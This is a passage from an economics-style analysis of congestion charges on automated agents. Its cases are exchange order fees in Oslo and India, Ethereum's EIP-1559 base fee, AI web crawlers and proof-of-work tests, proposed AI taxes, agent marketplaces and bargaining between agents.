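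The exemptions protected market makers. When a share price moves, a market maker replaces both its buy and sell offers, and one change normally improves on the old price, so at most half of these changes counted towards the fee. This may explain why Jørgensen and colleagues found no significant harm to spreads or to the volume on offer. They also found no sign that trading had moved to rival exchanges, where Oslo-listed shares traded without the fee.

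It is less clear that the fee reduced the load. In May 2012, there were 64 cases where a trader sent more than 50 orders per trade in a stock. In September, when the fee began, the ratio of orders to trades in those cases was on average 36% lower. But it rose by an average of 54% in the other cases, and extreme values tend to move back towards the average even without a fee. In a comparison of high-ratio and low-ratio stocks, the fall for the high-ratio stocks was not statistically significant.

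India's 2009 fee is the closest of these to a congestion charge. The exchange had limited capacity and complained that orders with little chance of trading were slowing everybody else's. Aggarwal and colleagues compared 39 stocks whose futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) came under the fee with 39 similar stocks that had no futures. After the fee was introduced, traders sent fewer orders per trade in the futures market, trading there became cheaper, and those who posted offers lost less to faster traders.

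However, some of the activity moved from futures to the underlying shares, where the fee did not apply and the number of orders per trade rose. The drop in the futures market therefore probably overstates the reduction in load across the whole exchange. The study also provides little evidence about the busiest stocks, because the 100 most traded had no close match among stocks without futures.

India's securities regulator, which was worried about algorithmic trading in general, imposed the 2012 fee. Traders could avoid it by placing orders within 1% of the last price, and they moved orders into that band. The overall ratio of orders to trades stayed the same.

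Uniform fees seem to have harmed market makers in Canada and Italy, but India's uniform fee helped them. This is probably because extra orders in India really were delaying others, so market makers gained more from the shorter queue than they lost in fees. Oslo's exemptions seem to have protected useful orders, while India's gave traders an easy way to avoid the fee. An exemption is therefore safe only if traders have to do less harm to qualify for it.

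### Ethereum's automatic price

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that thousands of computers store and update. Each computer has to process every transaction, and each block of transactions has limited room. Ethereum measures the work in units of gas. A simple payment uses 21,000 units, while setting up a new program on the network uses at least 53,000, so a price per unit of gas reflects load better than a flat price per message.

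Until August 2021, users bid against each other for room and paid whatever they had bid. An upgrade known as EIP-1559 then introduced a base fee that every transaction must pay per unit of gas. After each block, the network calculates

next base fee = base fee × [1 + (1/8) × (gas used − target)/target].

At launch, the target was 15 million units and the maximum 30 million. A full block raises the base fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by the same percentage, so six full blocks in a row double it. The network destroys the base fee, and users can add a tip to get faster service.

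The fee settles only when average use equals the target, so the formula sets whatever price holds use at the level the designers chose, without measuring harm. In the request-rate example, a target of 1/3 would bring the charge to the correct 1/3, but a target of 0.4 would bring it to 0.2, half the harm each request would then do.

The rule also has to adjust at the right speed. Call the adjustment rate *d*, which is 1/8 on Ethereum, and let ε be the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. Near the right price, each update multiplies the remaining error by

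1 − *d*·ε.

In the request-rate example, ε is 1/2 at the optimum. If agents settle after every update, the error shrinks by a sixteenth each time at Ethereum's rate. The rule is then a form of the logistic map, a standard example in chaos theory. The price overshoots when *d* is above 2, never settles when *d* is above 4, and becomes chaotic when *d* passes about 5.1.

*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) shows through theory and experiments that Ethereum's base fee also either stabilises or becomes chaotic, depending on the adjustment rate and market conditions. At a rate of 1/8, the formula above predicts instability if a 1% price rise cuts use by more than 16%. That could happen if many bots chase the same profit and all give up at about the same price.

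Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, compared transactions just before and after the upgrade. They measured delays directly by recording when each transaction reached the network's waiting area. Waiting times fell significantly, even for users who kept bidding in the old way. Fees did not fall overall, but prices varied less within each block and users could more easily work out what to bid.

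These gains don't show that the base fee corrected an externality. The upgrade also let blocks grow to twice their former maximum size when demand was high, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this flexibility and the simpler bidding both shortened the waits. Sudden peaks in load were about as frequent as before. Larger blocks also take longer to reach every computer, and competing versions of the record appeared at a rate about 3% higher than before. Liu and colleagues cite work that found "intense and chaotic oscillations" in block sizes after the upgrade and proposed a different adjustment rule to reduce them.

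The upgrade also changed the incentives of miners, who assembled the blocks at the time. A miner could profit by choosing which transactions to include and in what order, for instance by putting its own trade ahead of somebody else's. These profits made up a much larger share of miners' income once the network began to destroy the base fee. Liu and colleagues warn that this might encourage miners to invest more in pursuing such profits.

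### Trading bots and cheap block space

The base fee depends on how full blocks are, so it can fall to almost nothing when there is spare room, even though other people's computers still have to process every transaction. Trading bots take advantage of this on the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. They look for price differences between exchanges by sending a stream of transactions, each of which checks prices when it runs and stops if there is no profit. If a transaction costs a fraction of a cent, a bot can afford hundreds of failures for each success.

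Flashbots, a research and development company that studies such trading, reported in June 2025 that these bots used more than half the gas on several leading networks of this kind but paid only a small share of the fees. It also reported that one of these networks, Base, had increased its capacity over the preceding winter and that bots had taken up most of the added capacity.

The update rule should produce this result. More capacity raises the target, so the fee falls until some new use becomes worthwhile, and an automated search for rare profits can expand almost without limit. The bots respond to the price as the theory assumes, but the price is too low because it covers only the crowding in each block, not the cost of processing and storing the transactions. A minimum fee equal to that cost would discourage the least valuable searches even when blocks have plenty of room.

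### Web crawlers and the cost of a page

AI companies use crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, to collect training data and to answer users' questions. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Bots accounted for at least 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve, but only about 35% of page views.

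Bots cost Wikimedia more per page view than people do because of the pages they request. People mostly visit popular pages, which Wikimedia caches in data centres near its readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which must come from the central servers. On Wikimedia's figures, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to cause expensive traffic. A single price per page would therefore be too high for most human visits and too low for most crawling. A better charge would depend on which server supplies the page.

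Small projects can face large bills from crawlers. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, at a cost of more than $5,000. That is about $0.07 per gigabyte, so a 100-kilobyte page costs less than a thousandth of a cent to send. Pages generated on request cost more, and these figures don't include the delay to other visitors when a server is overloaded.

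Website owners have since begun asking crawlers to pay. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the web, started a trial of "pay per crawl". The website owner sets a price per request, and a crawler that has not agreed to pay receives a "payment required" response that states the price, after which it can pay or leave.

This is mainly a price for content. An owner who asks one cent for that 100-kilobyte page is charging over a thousand times its bandwidth cost. That might be reasonable payment for an article, but it does not measure the harm done to other visitors. The owner also has no reason to lower the price at night, when the server is idle, or to raise it for a page that takes the server more work to generate. An owner who sets the price to maximise profit may reduce useful crawling below the social optimum, like the profit-seeking owner in the request-rate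 example, who charged more than the Pigouvian price.

### Paying with computation

Many free software projects have little interest in selling their pages and only want to keep their servers running. Since early 2025, some have installed Anubis, a program by the developer Xe Iaso that makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before loading the site. The browser tries numbers until a standard calculation gives a result that begins with a set number of zeros. If the result must begin with four zeros in base 16, this takes 16⁴, or about 65,000, attempts on average. The browser then receives a pass that lasts several days.

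The desktop software project GNOME tried Anubis on its code-hosting site and reported in March 2025 that only about 3% of 81,000 requests in two and a half hours had passed the test. Most of the rest probably came from bots, although some people may have given up or had browsers that could not run the test.

The puzzle has two weaknesses as a Pigouvian charge. A crawler that keeps its pass solves the puzzle once and can then make thousands of requests, so the charge for each further request is zero. An ordinary processor can also make 65,000 attempts in a small fraction of a second, which would hardly deter a company with a data centre. The puzzle works best against crawlers that can't run it, or that discard the pass and change their address with every request. In August 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit code-hosting site, reported that some crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles.

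Making the puzzles harder would not make them a good charge, because nobody receives the computing that visitors use up. If every agent in the request-rate example had to use up 1/3 of a unit of computing per request, use would fall to the optimal 1/3, but each agent would net only 1/18, less than half of the 1/8 it gets with no charge. Any charge of this kind makes identical agents worse off, because the waste outweighs the benefit of shorter delays. A puzzle can help only if it burdens mainly crawlers and takes very little computing from people.

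### How quickly the price has to change

Several of these charges changed too slowly to guide software that reacts within milliseconds. Canadian traders still get their bill the following month. In Oslo, the exchange counted orders over a month, so a trader with too many could in principle make up for it later that month. Jørgensen and colleagues report that traders did so, but the effect was small. Where a trader's order-to-trade ratio in a stock was above 50 in the first half of September 2012, it fell by about 3% on average in the second half, and the median change was zero.

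People also had to correct the fixed rates by hand. India's exchange cut its 2009 fee and raised the thresholds after nine months, once the number of orders per trade had fallen. The regulator doubled its own fee in May 2013, but a higher rate could do little about orders that traders had moved into the exempt band.

Ethereum's rule avoids these delays by setting a new price with every block, and users know the price before they decide what to pay. A website could use a similar rule to raise the price of a request as its central servers approach capacity, and charge much less for a page already stored near the reader. The rule would need a minimum price to cover the cost of requests at quiet times, and it would have to apply to crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers. Detecting those crawlers is much harder than changing the price, and any that pass as human visitors pay nothing.

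## Who could apply such a charge, and what are the alternatives?

Exchanges and regulators set the charges on stock orders, a network's own software sets those on block space, and website owners set those on crawling. An AI agent's developer or owner could also apply a charge, even if the service the agent uses does not.

| Designer | Agents it reaches | What it can observe | Its own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
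| Developer | Every copy of its models | Behaviour in training; tokens it bills | Keeping customers |
| Owner | Its own agents | Their tasks, results and bills | Its own costs |
| Platform | Agents on its metered channels | Load, delay, requests per account | Revenue |
| Government | Agents and companies in its territory | Electricity, computing, sales | Public welfare, subject to lobbying |

Customers pay for agents that get their own work done, so a developer that trained its agents to hold back would probably lose business unless its competitors did the same. It could more easily sell agents that respond to a service's stated price, because such agents also lower the customer's bill.

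An owner counts only the delay that its agents cause one another. If it runs a tenth of the agents in the request-rate example, its best internal charge is about 0.03 per request, which leaves the platform to charge the other 0.30.

A platform can measure delay directly, so it is the natural candidate to set a congestion charge, but how close its charge comes to the correct one depends on competition. In the request-rate example, a single profit-seeking owner charges 0.50 per request instead of the Pigouvian 0.33. If two owners each run half the capacity, and agents choose the service with the lower total of price and delay, the most profitable price is 0.40. With ten owners it is 0.345, and with very many it approaches 0.33. An owner with many rivals must account for congestion because customers leave when the service slows, but it still ignores any harm its customers' agents do elsewhere.

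A government can reach all these platforms at once, but it rarely knows which server is overloaded at a given minute. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also warns that AI companies have the means to shape a tax in their favour, while the workers and residents it should help are dispersed. If the tax is high, companies may move their computing elsewhere. For congestion, it might be better for platforms to set the price and for the government to use competition law to keep it from rising too far.

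### Taxes on harm and taxes for revenue

Most current proposals to tax AI have little to do with the harm agents do to one another. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* gives three reasons for such taxes: correcting harm, redistributing gains and paying for oversight. People who bear the costs of AI, such as residents near a data centre whose electricity bills rise, seldom share in the profits. Oversight needs steady funding, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received at most $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Taxes are also practical, since tax offices already exist and the US Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority.

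These aims call for different taxes. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. That could spread the gains from AI, but it would not raise the cost of an additional request. Virginia's new tax on data centres' electricity does raise a marginal cost, but it charges for power rather than congestion. Even a power tax can have different bases. Taxing electricity used encourages companies to use less, while taxing reserved capacity encourages them to make their demand more predictable. Unpredictable demand is also harmful, because utilities that build too much capacity may recover the cost from residents. Ohio therefore makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

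A single rate can't be ideal for both correction and revenue. In the request-rate example, the correct charge of 1/3 raises 1/9 per agent. A charge of 1/2 raises the most, 1/8, but reduces use too much. If each unit of revenue lets the government cut other taxes that waste 0.3 of a unit, the best charge is about 0.38. So a government with other uses for the money has a reason to charge somewhat more than the harm.

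Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a percentage added to the price of the text units that AI companies sell. The tax is not a charge on harm between agents. It is meant to replace the tax revenue that governments lose if AI displaces workers, and to let countries without AI companies of their own collect a share. It would apply where the customer is, whichever country hosts the model.

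They would tax only final consumers, so as not to discourage investment. A company's programming agents would presumably be exempt, although their requests slow a shared service as much as anyone else's. Tokens are also a poor measure of load. An agent that generates 50,000 tokens while planning and then sends one request would pay fifty times as much tax as an agent that writes a 1,000-token script that sends 10,000 requests.

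Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because a more efficient model may produce the same text with half the operations. The token tax would then stay the same, which is appropriate if it is a proxy for the value of displaced work, but a charge for electricity use should fall by about half.

Cloud companies would enforce the tax by checking token counts from outside. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate for each type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's internal records. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods still need research, and that companies running open models on their own machines could escape the tax.

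Protecting workers can sometimes also correct an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites a proposal for a Pigouvian tax on automation by Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that laid-off workers spend less and so reduce other firms' sales. But this harm comes from replacing workers, so the right tax rate would not depend on how busy a server is.

### Markets built for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building markets in which AI agents trade with one another, perhaps in their own currency. It calls these "sandbox economies" because the designer limits how far trouble inside them can spread to the human economy. An operator that records every transaction could charge agents for shared resources as they use them. It could also use prices to direct agents towards a public goal, such as research on a disease.

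*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes four layers of protection. The main one is market design, and the others are safety work on individual agents, monitoring and regulation. Agents in these markets would get outside data only through approved gateways, so they could not avoid a Pigouvian charge by switching to an unmetered channel.

Keeping agents inside the market is difficult. A completely sealed market would be useless, and no single participant controls how open the market is. Tomašev and colleagues expect a largely open agent economy to emerge by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it. Each owner may gain by letting its own agents trade outside the market, so the market's boundary is a shared resource.

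There must also be somebody to bill for a charge. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no equivalent of the identity and registration systems that let people and firms make contracts. One solution is to register each agent to a person or company that is liable for what it does. Another is to make the agent a legal person with its own assets, which a court could seize, but this would limit any charge to what the agent owns.

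### Letting agents bargain

Caps and liability, like charges, need an authority to set or enforce them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could instead make a private deal that benefits both, if bargaining took little time and money. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make bargaining quick and cheap enough for everyday use. Residents' agents might quote a price for bringing diesel fumes into their street to a delivery lorry's agent, which would either pay or choose another route.

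Bargaining works best between a few parties. If two companies each run half the agents in the request-rate example, they could agree to cut back from 0.40 to the optimal 1/3 without any charge. If a platform then added the full charge and kept the money, it would do harm, as it would with a single fleet.

Suppose 10,000 agents with separate owners share the service. At the optimum, one more request costs each of the others about 1/30,000, so individual deals are worthwhile only if negotiating each one costs less than that. AI agents might manage this, but they would still have trouble agreeing. If everyone else keeps an agreement, an agent that stays out nets 1/18 more than a member does. If the agreement takes effect only when everybody signs, each agent can demand extra for its signature. Even if each were 99.9% likely to accept, all 10,000 would do so only about once in 22,000 attempts.

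Krier suggests that groups could avoid such holdouts by bargaining as a club. If someone wants to put up an ugly building, each homeowner privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price and an excessive demand may make the deal fail, but the homeowner whose figure sets the price can gain. Suppose the builder will pay up to 150 in total, nine homeowners would accept 5 each, and the tenth needs 12. The lowest common price that all ten would accept is 12, or 120 in total. If the tenth homeowner asks for 14, the total is 140, so the deal still goes through and everyone gets 14.

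Krier would also impose two charges. People who block a project by naming a very high price would pay a regular fee based on that price, and a group that vetoes a project would compensate those who lose by the veto. Somebody has to set and collect these charges, so bargaining on this scale would need a designer too.

The agents also have to know who must pay whom. If everyone has a right to send requests, those who want faster service must pay others to hold back. Owners could then create thousands of agents and collect payment for keeping them idle. Krier calls the initial division of rights a constitutional choice because it affects who ends up richer. Krier would start from existing law, but that law may not make clear who has a right to send requests to a public website.

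Easy communication may not make owners more reasonable, either. Hadfield and Koh note that people often do better if they send a negotiator who is less eager to agree. Owners could give their agents almost any bargaining attitude, and if they all made their agents stubborn, good deals would fail. But agents that can read each other's source code may be able to make credible promises that people can't, even in a single encounter.

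If a service has an owner, the owner can replace all these bargains with one price, because the Pigouvian charge is the sum of what an agent would owe all the others. Krier accepts that the state has to prohibit activities that risk dangers such as an engineered pandemic, and that neither bargaining nor a price is suitable for them.

### Information instead of a price

A designer could also try to change agents' choices by giving them information. Lu (2025), in *Persuade or Price?*, compared this with a tax in a laboratory experiment with 170 people. In each round, each member of a group of five chose one of two boxes. Box A paid 30 points in a good state and 10 in a bad one, and the two states were equally likely. Box B paid 30 − 5*X*, where *X* was the number of people who chose it. The group earned the most points in total if nobody chose B in the good state and two people did in the bad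 state.

After ten ordinary rounds, half the participants faced a 5-point tax on Box B, and the others received private recommendations from a computer. In the good state, the computer recommended A to all five people. In the bad state, it recommended B to two people and A to three. Someone told to choose B therefore knew the state was bad, while someone told to choose A knew only that it was probably good. If everyone had followed the recommendations, the average group payoff would have been 110 points, compared with 105 for the best response to the tax and 100 for the equilibrium with neither tax nor recommendations.

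Lu reports that average payoffs started at about 93 in both treatments, then rose to 95.7 with the tax and fell to 87.3 with the recommendations. But under the payoff formula, the average payoff depends only on the mean and spread of *X*, and Lu's figures for *X* imply different averages.

| Treatment and state | Average *X* before | Average *X* after | Implied group payoff before | Implied group payoff after |
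|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, good state | 1.85 | 1.33 | 126.7 | 138.4 |
| Tax, bad state | 2.00 | 1.38 | 65.1 | 63.1 |
| Information, good state | 1.90 | 1.28 | 127.0 | 137.1 |
| Information, bad state | 1.73 | 2.49 | 63.3 | 64.1 |

Both treatments raised the average payoff by about 5 points, to just under 101, when the two states are weighted equally and the tax is left out because it is a transfer. Lu's conclusion that information made people worse off therefore doesn't follow from how they behaved. The recommendations also got people to choose B more often in the bad state than in the good one, which a fixed tax can't do.

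However, about 27% of those told to choose A chose B, which Lu describes as a gamble that others would comply. If everyone else followed the advice, choosing B lowered that person's payoff by only 1.25 points on average. In the bad state, the number choosing B also rose gradually over the ten rounds, so the advice might have become less effective in a longer experiment.

Information can replace a price only if agents lack knowledge that would change what they want to do. The people in Lu's experiment didn't know the state. An agent in the request-rate example already knows how busy the service is and still gains by overusing it, so telling it the truth about congestion would not help. Advice might be more useful for Ezaki and colleagues' AI agents, which crowded onto one of two identical roads. Privately recommending one road to half of them and the other road to the rest would leave none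 with a reason to switch.

### Whose costs count

The mean field proof takes social cost as given. This cost is an average over agents, so a company with a thousand agents counts a thousand times as much as a person with one, and people who use the service without an agent don't count. Suppose each request in the request-rate example also costs human visitors a total of 0.2 in delay. The right charge then rises from 0.33 to 0.47, and agents' use falls to 0.27. If the designer gives human visitors' delay twice the weight of agents' delay, the charge is 0.60 and use is 0.20.

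Measuring delay cannot settle what these weights should be. Tomašev and colleagues want a democratic process to choose the goals of their markets, and acknowledge that progress on one goal can damage another. An environmental target, for example, might slow the growth of poorer economies. Private bargaining doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because it gives more weight to those who can pay more. As Krier notes, a poor farmer who needs cash now may accept a low price for letting a factory pollute.

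Who receives the revenue is a separate decision. In the earlier example with heavy and light users, equal refunds left heavy users with 0.253 and light users with 0.120. If the designer shares the revenue in proportion to past use instead, the figures are 0.298 and 0.076. Use of the service is the same either way, as long as the refund doesn't depend on current use. But if owners expect refunds based on past use, they have a reason to use the service more before the charge begins. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that the government may spend a tax's revenue on something else unless the law reserves it for the people harmed.

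Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user the same budget of agent currency to bid for shared resources. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" is passed if nobody would rather have somebody else's purchases and leftover money. A charge with equal refunds passes this test in the example, because both kinds of user face the same price and receive the same refund. A fixed, untradable quota of 1/3 for each user would also treat them alike, but would reduce the average net gain from 0.187 to 0.167.

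Even with equal budgets, users with more capable agents could get more for the same money. The budgets would have to go to people rather than agents, because owners can create agents at will. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to prove that each claimant is a different person, such as an iris scan or vouching by people whose identity has already been confirmed. A refund paid to each verified person could also reach people who have no agent but put up with the slower service.
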